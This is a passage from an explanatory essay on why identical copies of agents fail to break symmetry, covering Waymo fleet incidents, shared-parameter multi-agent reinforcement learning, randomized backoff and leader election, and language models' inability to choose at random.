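Many of the other videos show several cars responding the same way to the same obstacle. Six cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, stopped at one San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes, according to a January 2023 tweet about a friend's video, quoted in Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). In Atlanta in 2026, three Waymo cars each stopped at the line before a broken traffic light flashing red, and together they blocked the road in one direction, the Miami Herald reported. In November 2026, 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco. Herger's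 *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (2026) suggests that a double solid line kept them from passing.

These are failures of correlation rather than of symmetry breaking, because none of the 23 cars needed another to make a different choice before it could move. The shared policy increased the number of cars that got stuck, since if one car would wait behind the van, so would every car that arrived after it. In a mixed stream of drivers, somebody would probably have crossed the line, legally or not.

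A shared policy can also make many vehicles need help at the same time. Waymo said in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out signals across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, but some froze and caused traffic jams. A check that causes little delay at one broken signal may cause longer delays when a large part of the fleet needs it at once.

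Copies of the same controller can also set each other off, as when Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot began honking at one another at night in the summer of 2024. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* traces this to a safety feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed toward the car. Cars in the lot were constantly reversing near other Waymo cars, which led to chain reactions of honking. Sophia Tung, a software engineer, livestreamed the lot and recorded up to an hour of honking around 4 a.m.

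Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli, quoted on the news page *Self-driving cars*, said the feature had worked well in the city but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. The rule rarely fired elsewhere, and on an ordinary street the vehicle reversing toward a Waymo car is usually not another Waymo. The lot was full of cars running the same controller, so they triggered the rule in one another all night.

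The cars honked again at 4 a.m. on the Saturday after the first fix, and Waymo issued another patch, according to *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)*. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that engineers can patch the software and immediately update every vehicle in the fleet. But the updated cars are still copies of one another, so a mistake in the patch reaches all of them too.

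Giving the cars different rules would not necessarily help, because the rules can clash, as they did in the simulated emergency-vehicle scenes.

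## What training with shared parameters does to the problem

Waymo's cars are copies because the company installs the same software in all of them. Many other agents are copies from the start of training, because their developers use a single neural network to control them all. Researchers call this parameter sharing because the agents share the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Sharing parameters reduces the computation needed to train the agents, but it limits what they can learn to do together.

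### One network for every agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents trains together, often with one reward for the whole team. When the agents share one network instead of each having their own, it learns from every agent's experience, so ten agents give it ten times as much data as one agent would.

The drawback is that the agents are then copies. Their network usually outputs a probability for each action. An agent can sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one (greedy selection), which makes the policy deterministic. Two copies that sample can act differently, but if they observe the same thing, neither is more likely than the other to go first.

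In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used two games to measure the benefit and the drawback of sharing parameters. The first game rewards agents for choosing different actions. An agent earns 1 if nobody else picks its action, and 1/k if k agents pick it. In the second, everybody earns 1 if all choices match, and less otherwise. The agents played repeated rounds and saw everyone's previous choices.

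| Number of agents | Must differ, one network | Must differ, separate networks | Must match, one network | Must match, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

When the agents had to differ, the shared network scored 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which is what a team earns if everyone picks the same action. The trained pair did worse than two agents tossing fair coins, who would have averaged 0.75. When the agents had to match, the shared network scored perfectly at every team size, while sixteen separate networks scored close to the minimum.

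### The most a shared policy can earn

In the XOR game, where two players earn 1 only if their choices differ, a shared deterministic policy scores 0. If the policy instead picks the first action with probability α and each copy draws independently, the average reward is the probability that their choices differ, 2α(1 − α). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at α = 1/2. Fu, Yu and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no amount of training can raise a shared policy's average reward above 0.5.

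Two separate networks can score 1, since one can learn to pick the first action and the other the second. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradient methods, which shift probability toward actions that bring more reward, can find this solution. Once one network picks the first action more often, the other gets more reward by picking the second more often.

Separate networks don't help every training method. Some popular methods learn a score for each of an agent's actions and have every agent take its highest-scoring action. In the XOR game, "first, second" and "second, first" are equally good, but if one agent scores its first action higher, the method has to treat one of these combinations as worse. If both agents score their actions equally, the method can't tell the good combinations from the bad ones.

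Fu and colleagues also tested a longer version of the problem, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and must swap places. They lose points at every step until they arrive. Separate networks scored −0.48, the best possible result, while a shared network scored −0.64. Two action-scoring methods did much worse, at −1.18 and −1.48.

Fair coins are a poor choice in the doorway game because crashes are so costly. Suppose each robot in the equal-shares version goes with probability q. Exactly one robot goes with probability 2q(1 − q), which earns each robot 1.5. Both go with probability q², which costs each robot 4. The average payoff per robot is therefore:

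3q(1 − q) − 4q² = 3q − 7q²

This is highest at q = 3/14, or about 21%, where each robot earns about 0.32. Both robots then wait in 61.7% of encounters, exactly one goes in 33.7%, and they crash in 4.6%. If they flipped fair coins, each would earn −0.25, which is worse than never moving. If exactly one robot went every time, they would earn 1.5 each.

### Why retraining one copy doesn't help

Suppose an engineer tries to improve on 0.32 by retraining one of the two robots while the other still goes with probability 3/14. For the retrained robot, going has an expected reward of 1.5 × 11/14 − 4 × 3/14, or about 0.32. Waiting has the same expected reward, 1.5 × 3/14, so training on the reward can't improve the robot's policy.

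Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that, in any common-payoff game, a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to it raises the payoff. No single copy can then gain by changing alone.

The proof supposes the opposite, that one copy could gain by switching to some action. If every copy shifts a tiny probability ε toward that action, the chance that exactly one copy's choice changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two change at once is proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The shift's effect on the payoff therefore comes almost entirely from cases where one copy switches alone, so the payoff rises. This contradicts the starting assumption that no small change to the shared policy would improve it.

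The robots can still do better if they both change at the same time in opposite directions. If one goes with probability 3/14 + d and the other with 3/14 − d, each earns 0.32 + 7d², so any difference between them helps. The best shared policy is a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, which is the highest point along the road but the lowest along the ridge. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally best shared policy is unstable in this way exactly when it randomizes.

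To see how often that happens, they generated common-payoff games with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size of the game. Real tasks don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are weak evidence about any particular application.

Breaking symmetry isn't always worthwhile. In another example from the paper, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action a. They earn slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Unless the robots have a reliable way to decide which one chooses b, they should all choose a.

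The theorem's proof doesn't directly cover policies that draw a continuous quantity, such as a robot's speed, from a bell curve, because these policies can't move a little probability onto one exact value. The theorem also requires equal payoffs. With unequal shares, q = 3/14 is still the best shared policy, but a robot gets 0.71 for going now and only 0.21 for waiting, so each owner would want a more aggressive robot.

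### Learners that start out identical

Giving each agent a separate network doesn't necessarily solve the problem if the networks start out identical. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi et al.) proves that identically initialized learners in symmetric anti-coordination games stay on a symmetric path throughout training. The path leads to the only Nash equilibrium in which all agents use the same mixed strategy, and this equilibrium is again a saddle point.

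If two learners have equal parameters and make equal updates, their parameters stay equal. The same induction shows that identical processors on a ring stay identical. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) relies on this fact in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

The doorway game with unequal shares shows how the trap works. Suppose robot A goes with probability p and robot B with probability q, and each keeps adjusting its own probability to raise its own payoff. A's payoff is 2p + q − 7pq, so A gains from raising p at a rate of 2 − 7q. Likewise, B gains from raising q at a rate of 2 − 7p. If p and q start equal, the two rates are equal, and both robots make the same adjustments until they reach 2/7. Each then gets about 0.29, even less than the 0.32 from the best shared policy, because each robot's updates ignore the effect on the other's payoff.

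If p and q differ at all, the difference grows. With a step size of 0.01, it grows by 7% per step, so a difference of one in a million reaches 0.1 after about 170 steps. Soon one robot always goes and the other always waits. Learners that train separately on their own noisy experience may break the symmetry this way without help, but robots that share one network can't, because they have only one probability between them.

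Karuturi and colleagues call their measure of the resulting welfare loss the Price of Monoculture. Their diversity threshold, δ*, applies to differences between the agents' architectures. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site gives no formula or value for either quantity, and no explanation of how there can be a threshold when the equilibrium is unstable. In the doorway calculation, even the smallest difference in probability grows.

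The abstract reports sharp changes at the predicted thresholds and significant welfare gaps in experiments with policy gradient learners, language models in a repeated contest where both players suffer if both are aggressive, and simulated firms choosing how much to produce. The p-values, all below 10⁻⁸, rule out chance as an explanation for the gaps but don't show how large they were. In the doorway game the gap is large, since robots that took turns would average 1.5 each rather than 0.29.

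### Giving each agent an index

Agents can be interchangeable and still need to behave differently. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines two agents as the same type if swapping them, and relabelling everything else to match, only swaps their payoffs under every possible policy. The players in the XOR game are the same type by this definition, yet their best policies are opposites. Other-play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, uses symmetries of the same general kind.

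A common fix is to add each agent's number to its input, usually as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's place. The agents still share a network, but their inputs now differ. In the bridge game, this was enough for a shared network to reach the best possible score. Fu and colleagues also tried it on ten battles from the video game StarCraft, and adding the number raised the win rate in nine of them. The largest gain was from 35% to 89%. They advise developers to always include information that identifies the agent.

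Indices let agents that share a network behave differently, but training may not produce that behaviour. In Tessera and colleagues' game where agents must differ, a shared network with indices scored 0.64 with two agents but only 0.13 with sixteen, because the agents' updates conflicted. When two agents see the same thing but need to act differently, an update that helps one makes the shared parameters worse for the other. Removing the observations and leaving only the index nearly eliminated the conflict and raised the scores. Since most tasks require observations, Tessera and colleagues built a second network that turns each index into a separate set of parameters. On a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, this method performed as well as separate networks.

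A different group, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), found a failure that gets worse as teams grow, described in *Solving the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In their task, a team earns more reward as more agents cross a fragile bridge, but if all of them cross, the bridge collapses and the team earns nothing. Every agent knew its own index. Trained with a version of PPO, a standard algorithm, teams of three and five learned to leave one agent behind. Teams of six sometimes failed, and teams of seven or more scored zero.

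The agents failed because they almost never saw the bridge collapse early in training. With ten actions and fifteen agents acting nearly at random, all of them cross together about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The algorithm therefore learns only that crossing is rewarded, and pushes every agent toward it. Staying behind becomes worthwhile for one agent only when the other fourteen cross, on average, more than 82% of the time. The algorithm also rewards agents for continuing to explore, which in large teams keeps their probability of crossing below that level.

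Indices also tie a neural network to one team size, because the row of zeros has one place for each agent. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) describes this problem for agents that each maintain one section of Swiss railway track. It replaces the index with features of the section's position, such as how many other sections it connects to. A policy trained on 52 sections can then run on a railway network of 1,016 sections. But two sections in mirror-image positions can have the same connections, so some versions of the system need extra information to tell them apart.

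### Acting in sequence

Agents can also choose one after another, with each seeing the choices already made. In the XOR game, the first player picks either action and the second picks the other. Both can use the same network because the second player's input includes the first player's choice.

This lets a team learn several good solutions instead of settling on one. Fu, Yu and colleagues tested it on a four-player version of the XOR game, in which only 24 of the 256 possible combinations of actions earn a reward. Agents that acted in sequence learned to produce all 24, while separate networks always settled on one. On the bridge, the first agent sometimes crossed and sometimes waited, and the second responded correctly either way.

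The agents have to broadcast their choices, and training takes longer, particularly in large teams. Patil and colleagues raise the more basic objection that somebody has to decide who chooses first, and identical agents with no central controller can't do that without already having a way to break symmetry.

### Diamond Attention

Patil and colleagues propose an architecture called Diamond Attention, which ranks agents by random numbers instead of fixed indices. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The resulting ranking controls each agent's attention, the part of the network that sets how much weight the agent gives to other agents and to tasks.

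A mask applies the ranking by blocking each agent's attention to every agent with a lower number. Suppose three robots draw 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. All three can attend to every task, but the first can't attend to the other robots. The second can attend to the first, and the third can attend to both. The robots run the same network, but the mask makes it process different information for each one, so it can produce different actions.

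Patil and colleagues tested this on the XOR game, both with greedy selection and with random draws from the policy. They also trained teams of two with three available actions, then tested teams of three.

| Method | Two players, greedy | Two players, random draws | Trained on two, tested on three, greedy | Trained on two, tested on three, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard methods | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
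| Diamond Attention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond Attention without the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Dropout instead of the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer (acts in sequence) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The standard methods scored 0.5, the same as two agents each flipping a fair coin. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did no better, so adding noise isn't enough. The agents need a random ranking that they can all see and that the network is built to use.

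Diamond Attention's ranking worked for two players, but with three it scored 0, below the 0.22 that random choice would earn. Diamond Attention did solve the three-player game when trained on it directly. Training failed with five players, where random play succeeds less than 4% of the time and so provides little to learn from.

The version with the mask adapted better to new team sizes in richer tasks. After training on a StarCraft battle with five units on its side, it won 49.7% of battles with eight, while the version without the mask and the version with dropout won none. However, the mask lowered the win rate on the original battle from 100% to 83%. On a food-collecting task the mask made little difference, because food kept appearing in random places and so the agents saw different things.

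This works only if every agent receives all the others' broadcast numbers within the same time step, before it acts. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that agents with only point-to-point links would need a separate procedure for reaching agreement, which would itself require coordination.

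## Randomization and backoff

Engineers have used random draws since the 1970s to keep identical machines from transmitting, retrying or taking charge at the same moment. The random ranking in Diamond Attention is a recent example. The method works only if each copy makes its own private draw.

### Repeating the coin flip

If each of the two robots at the door independently goes with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), as in the XOR game. This probability is at most 1/2 in a single round.

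The limit matters much less if the robots can draw again after a tie. With fair coins, they are still tied after k rounds with probability (1/2)^k, or about 0.1% after ten rounds. If each round breaks the tie with probability s, the robots need 1/s rounds on average, which is two for fair coins.

Robots that can exchange messages can make all their flips at once. Each sends the other a string of k random bits, and the one with the larger number goes first. Two strings match with probability 1/2^k. Larger groups need longer strings because they contain more pairs that could match. Patil and colleagues give the probability that n strings are all different as:

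2^k × (2^k − 1) × … × (2^k − n + 1) / 2^(nk)

They also proved that n identical players who must all choose different actions can't do better with the same bits. If the hundred restaurant assistants used 10-bit strings, the chance that all the strings would be different is less than 1%. With 32-bit strings, at least two would match about once in 870,000 attempts.

### One reply out of twenty

Copies that can't exchange messages have to break the tie through their actions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described such a problem in the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire tells 20 people that one of them can win a billion dollars by sending a telegram before noon the next day. The sender gets the money only if nobody else sends one, and the 20 aren't allowed to cooperate.

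If all 20 reason alike and reach a definite answer, either everybody replies or nobody does, and the money is lost. They do better if each replies with some probability q. Among n people, exactly one replies with probability:

nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

Raising q makes it more likely that somebody replies, but also that several people do. The probability of exactly one reply is highest at q = 1/n, where the group sends one telegram on average, and it then equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

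If each of 20 people replies with probability 1/20, the chance that exactly one replies is 0.95^19, or about 38%. Nobody replies 36% of the time, and two or more people reply 26% of the time. As the group grows, the chance of exactly one reply falls toward 1/e, about 37%, so a thousand people would do almost as well as twenty. If the group could see that it had failed and try again, it would need about 2.7 rounds on average.

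The 0.38 is the best chance of success for people who all follow the same rule and have nothing to tell them apart. To get close to it, they need to know roughly how many of them there are. If the 20 people believed there were 10 of them and each replied with probability 1/10, they would succeed 27% of the time. If they believed there were 100 and each replied with probability 1/100, they would succeed 17% of the time. If each flipped a fair coin to decide whether to reply, their chance would be about one in 52,000.

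### What correlation costs

These calculations assume independent draws. If two fair coin flips have correlation r, they differ with probability (1 − r)/2, so the average number of rounds rises to 2/(1 − r).

| Correlation | Chance of differing in one round | Average number of rounds | Still tied after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 20 | 60% |
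| 0.99 | 0.5% | 200 | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | They never differ | 100% |

The table assumes that the robots get a new chance to differ in every round. The most common cause of correlation in machines, a shared seed, breaks this assumption. Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. Two robots with the same generator and seed draw the same numbers as long as they stay in step.

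Suppose one in a hundred pairs of robots shares a seed. That pair never separates, while the other 99 separate after two rounds on average. The average correlation across all the pairs is only 0.01, so an engineer who measured only that average would miss the problem.

Robots can end up with the same seed if the manufacturer installs one disk image, seed included, on all of them. Some programs take the seed from the time at which the machine started, so a power cut that restarts a whole warehouse can also give many robots the same one. (Language models asked to choose at random have a further problem, since their choices are often biased.)

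Shared randomness is common enough to have caused security failures. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) cites a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices generated the same random keys for SSH, a system for remote login. It also cites a survey of online security certificates in which one in 172 had a key that shared a factor with another certificate's key, which is enough to break both keys.

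Fraigniaud and colleagues then worked out how much processors can share randomness and still elect a leader. In their model, each processor draws its random bits from one of several independent sources, and some processors may use the same source. If the processors communicate by posting anonymous messages that all can read, they can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source supplies just one processor. That processor will eventually draw a sequence of bits that no other processor has drawn. Processors that share a source remain identical forever, so none of them can be the leader.

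Private channels between each pair of processors make it easier to elect a leader. Suppose three processors share one seed and two share another. Each processor in the smaller group can pair off with one in the larger group, and the one left unpaired becomes the leader. With two processors on each seed, every processor may find a partner, which leaves none to become the leader. In general, the processors can elect a leader under every arrangement of their channels only if the sizes of the groups sharing a seed have no common factor greater than 1.

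### How randomness feeds the philosophers

Lehmann and Rabin's random rule for the five philosophers has each hungry one do the following:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose the left or the right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free and take it.
3. Check the other fork once. If it is free, take it and eat.
4. If it isn't free, put the first fork down and return to step 1.

If all five get hungry together, they all choose the same side with probability 1/16. Otherwise, some philosopher chooses the left fork while the neighbour on the right chooses the right fork. Neither reaches first for the fork between them, so the first of the two to pick up one fork and check for the other will find it on the table.

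In *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*, Lynch, Saias and Segala calculated how long this can take. Their unit of time is the longest that any philosopher waits before taking a step. Whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. Multiplying the bounds for two stages gives the 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, the philosophers reach an arrangement in which no neighbour threatens to take somebody's second fork, or get further. From there, somebody gets both forks with probability at least 1/4.

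After a failed attempt, the philosophers return to a state from which they can try again, so the expected time until one of them eats is at most 63 time units. This bound does not depend on the number of philosophers. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, so the actual wait should usually be shorter.

Their result holds even if a hostile scheduler sees every past coin flip and decides who moves next. Such a scheduler can make independent coins behave as if they were correlated. For example, it can let one philosopher flip, and let a second flip only if the first gets heads. In the runs where both flip, "heads, then tails" comes up half the time instead of a quarter. Proofs about randomized programs often go wrong by multiplying probabilities without accounting for the scheduler's choices.

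Lehmann and Rabin's first algorithm guarantees that some philosopher eats, but another could still go hungry forever. Their second algorithm addresses this by recording requests and most recent use at each fork. If a neighbour has requested a fork, a philosopher may take it only if the neighbour has used it more recently.

Both algorithms depend on the layout of the table. Herescu and Palamidessi, in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, considered tables where more than two philosophers can reach the same fork. With six philosophers and three forks, they found an order of moves that can keep every philosopher hungry forever under the first algorithm. The second algorithm works on some of these layouts but fails on others. In their own solution, the philosophers put random numbers on the forks instead of only choosing a side at random. The forks then differ from one another, and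 the philosophers can use the numbers to decide which fork to take first.

These failures require a scheduler that exploits every coin flip, and ordinary operating systems don't do that. But an engineer who reuses the algorithm on a different layout loses the guarantee, even if the system works in testing.

### Electing a leader on a ring

Itai and Rodeh used random draws to elect a leader on a ring of n identical processors that all know n. At first, all n processors are active. Their algorithm then runs in phases:

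1. If a processors are active, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Each candidate sends a token around the ring. After n steps every token is back where it started, and every processor has counted them.
3. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader.
4. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

With four active processors, a phase produces exactly one candidate 42% of the time, none 32% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Even on a large ring, the election takes about 2.44 phases on average. Repeating the Platonia draw until exactly one processor volunteered would take about 2.72, so eliminating non-candidates after a phase with several candidates saves little.

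A better version uses the positions of the tokens as well as their number. Each processor notes the steps at which tokens pass. If two tokens start at unevenly spaced points on the ring, every processor sees a different pattern, and all of them can work out which pattern comes first in a fixed order. The processor with that pattern becomes the leader. When the processors together send an average of one token per phase, this takes about 1.58 phases. With an average of three tokens, it takes about 1.05 phases, but each processor transmits about 3.2 bits in total instead of 1.6.

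These elections end with probability 1 and never produce two leaders, because the processors know the size of the ring and can count every candidate. If they don't know the size, they can't always find it out and stop with certainty. Itai and Rodeh showed that knowing the size to within a factor of two is enough.

### Ethernet and the doubling wait

Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one cable. If two transmitted at once, their signals collided and both messages were lost. Metcalfe and Boggs's *Ethernet* describes a network with no central controller, in which the computers compete for the cable and settle access statistically.

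The standard method is binary exponential backoff. A station that detects a collision stops transmitting and waits a random number of time slots, each 51.2 microseconds long on the classic 10-megabit network. It chooses 0 or 1 slots after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, and 0 to 7 after the third. The range keeps doubling until the tenth collision, and the station gives up after the sixteenth.

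After two stations collide, they choose the same slot on the first retry with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/8. The probability that all three retries collide is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. If the stations chose between two slots every time, it would be 1/8.

Doubling also solves the problem, familiar from the Platonia dilemma, of not knowing how many others are competing. Repeated collisions suggest that many stations want the cable. After seven collisions, a station chooses among 128 slots, which is about right for a hundred competitors but would waste time if there were only two.

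The same rule gives some stations an unfair advantage. Suppose stations A and B run identical software and both have many messages to send. After their first collision, A happens to draw the shorter wait and sends its message. A's collision count returns to zero for its next message, while B's stays at one. If they collide again, A chooses from two slots and B from four. A then draws the shorter wait with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8, and they tie otherwise. If A wins again, B chooses from eight slots at the next collision, and A's advantage grows from 5:1 to 13:1. Engineers call this the capture effect, because one station can hold the cable for a long run of messages while the other falls further behind.

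Modern wired networks mostly avoid collisions by giving each computer its own link to a switch. Wi-Fi devices still share a channel, and a radio generally can't detect a collision while it is transmitting. A Wi-Fi device that finds the channel busy therefore picks a random delay before its first attempt to send, instead of doing so only after a collision.

A Wi-Fi device draws a random number from a range called the contention window, typically 0 to 15 at first. The device counts down by one for each slot in which the channel is quiet, pauses while others transmit, and sends when it reaches zero. If no acknowledgement arrives, it assumes a collision and roughly doubles the window, up to a maximum of 1,023. Because the countdown pauses instead of restarting, a device that has already waited a long time doesn't lose its progress.

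Two devices that each draw a number from 0 to 15 collide on the first attempt with probability 1/16. With ten devices, two or more draw the same lowest number about 28% of the time. A larger starting window would reduce these collisions but would make a lone pair of devices wait longer for no benefit.

### Random timers in Raft

Raft is a widely used method for keeping identical records on several servers. One server acts as leader and regularly signals to the others that it is still working. If a server receives no signal for a set time, called the election timeout, it becomes a candidate, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. A candidate needs a majority to win.

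If all the servers had the same timeout, they could all become candidates at once and each vote for itself, so none would win. They would then wait the same amount of time and fail again. Raft reduces this risk by having each server choose its timeout at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Usually one server times out well before the others and collects the votes before another becomes a candidate. Each server draws a new timeout for every election, so a split vote is unlikely to recur many times.

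Raft's designers measured the effect by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster. To make split votes more likely, they had the leader send every server a signal just before each crash, so that the servers' timers restarted together.

| Range of timeouts | Time without a leader |
|---|---|
| 150 ms for every server | Consistently more than 10 seconds |
| 150–155 ms | Median of 287 ms |
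| 150–200 ms | At most 513 ms in 1,000 trials |

Randomizing election timeouts over a spread of five milliseconds cut the outage from more than ten seconds to about a third of a second. A wider spread mainly improved the worst cases. Shorter timeouts also helped, and a range of 12 to 24 milliseconds reduced the average outage to 35 milliseconds. But with timeouts this short, servers may start an election before a healthy leader's signal reaches them, so the designers recommend a range of 150 to 300 milliseconds.

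The designers had first tried giving the servers fixed ranks, but it was hard to decide how long a low-ranked server should wait before treating a higher-ranked one as failed. They revised the scheme several times, found new problems each time, and switched to random timeouts because these were simpler to understand.

### Many clients retrying at once

The same problem arises when many programs, called clients, send requests to a server at once. Suppose 100 clients send requests at noon to a server that can accept only ten at a time. The other 90 requests fail. If each of those clients waits one second before retrying, then two seconds, then four, and so on, the remaining clients always retry together, and the server accepts ten each time. The last ten get through 511 seconds after noon, though the server has been idle for most of that time.

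The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* attributes this failure of backoff to correlation and recommends adding jitter, a random change to each waiting time. With full jitter, each client waits for a random time between zero and the current limit, and only the limit doubles. If the 90 clients spread their retries over ten seconds, about nine would arrive each second. If each retry took half a second to process, the server would rarely have more than ten at once.

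Amazon Web Services (AWS) compared several versions of backoff in simulation. According to tianpan.co's *the thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), backoff without jitter did so badly that AWS had to leave it out of the comparison charts. Full jitter had the best combination of server load and completion time. Brooker notes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most AWS software development kits now support the method.

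Programs that call language models are prone to the same bursts. tianpan.co warns that several popular client libraries already add jitter, but developers then wrap them in their own simple retry loops, which synchronize the requests again. Retries in several layers also multiply. In an example from Amazon Builders' Library, a request passes through five layers of services, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts failing, its load can grow 243-fold (3^5). Random timing would spread those requests out but wouldn't reduce their number, so Amazon also limits how many retries a client may make.

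Clients can become synchronized without a shared starting signal. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which routers that sent regular messages at unrelated times gradually synchronized. Different start times would therefore not have prevented the problem. Floyd and Jacobson's remedy was to keep adding randomness, which broke the feedback that synchronized the routers.

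For scheduled jobs, the Amazon Builders' Library recommends a delay that varies between machines but not between runs on the same machine. Overloads then follow a regular pattern, which engineers can diagnose more easily than random overloads. However, two machines with the same delay will collide on every run.

Jitter can stop the hundred assistants from overwhelming a restaurant's booking system, but it doesn't add any tables. Suppose 99 of the assistants fail to get a table, and 99 other restaurants have one table each. If each of those assistants picks a restaurant at random, about 63 get a table on the first try. The other 36 have to try again, while 36 tables stand empty.

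### When one collision is too many

Ethernet and Raft can rely on random draws because a tie does little harm. An Ethernet collision wastes a fraction of a millisecond, and a split vote in Raft delays the choice of a leader. A tie is more serious at the door, where the two copies can crash into each other.

Suppose that in each one-second round, the two robots each independently move with probability q, and the rounds repeat until at least one robot moves. The encounter ends in a crash with probability q/(2 − q) and lasts 1/(2q − q²) rounds on average.

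| Chance of going each second | Chance of a crash | Average time until somebody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 1.3 seconds |
| 3/14 | 12% | 2.6 seconds |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 50 seconds |
| 1/500,000 | One in a million | Nearly 3 days |

For small q, halving the risk of a crash doubles the wait, so no choice of q makes robots that break the tie by moving both quick and safe.

They can avoid this trade-off by making the draw before either robot moves. Each robot sends a random number, and a robot enters the doorway only after both have confirmed which number is higher. If the numbers match or a message gets lost, both keep waiting and draw again. Similarly, each server in Raft has one vote per election and a leader needs a majority, so two servers can't both win the same election. The random timeouts affect only how soon a server wins.

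The waiting time still has no fixed limit. With fair coins, two robots remain tied after 20 rounds in about one in a million encounters. A fleet with a million encounters a day would average about one such case a day, so the robots need a safe way to keep waiting or call for help when their draws keep matching.

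## Whether language models can randomize

Most language models do badly when a prompt asks them to choose at random. Each copy of a model makes its own random draw for almost every word it writes, but two copies with the same prompt still often give the same answer.

### Why temperature is not a coin flip

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model gives every candidate a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. At temperature T, a candidate that scores g higher than another is e^(g/T) times as likely to be drawn.

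A fair coin flip therefore needs equal scores for "heads" and "tails", and models rarely produce them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between the two leading options in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On some tasks it was more than 14. A gap of 14 makes the leading option about 1.2 million times as likely as the next at temperature 1, and still 1,100 times as likely at 2, the highest setting available. To choose between two options 70% and 30% of the time, the model would need a temperature of about 17. The rest of its text would fall apart long before that. At temperature 2, the smaller GPT-4o-mini already added gibberish to 10–15% of its answers, as Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*

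When asked 200 times to flip a coin, GPT-4o answered "heads" 85% of the time. When asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its answers. If two assistants chose among a hundred restaurants this way, they would pick the same one at least 60% of the time (0.78² ≈ 0.61), compared with 1% if they chose uniformly at random. When told not to pick 42, the model mostly picked 37.

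Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured the share of probability that the model misplaced, which is 0 for a perfect randomizer. This share rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 after the last stage.

Newer models have the same problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues call it stochastic collapse in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They gave seven models 200 choices between equally good options, repeating each choice 50 times with reasoning turned off. When asked in English to toss a coin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side every time, and GPT-5.1 split 84 to 16. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split 70 to 30 in English and 50 to 50 in Spanish, but always gave the same side in Chinese. The more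 capable models tended to collapse more, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

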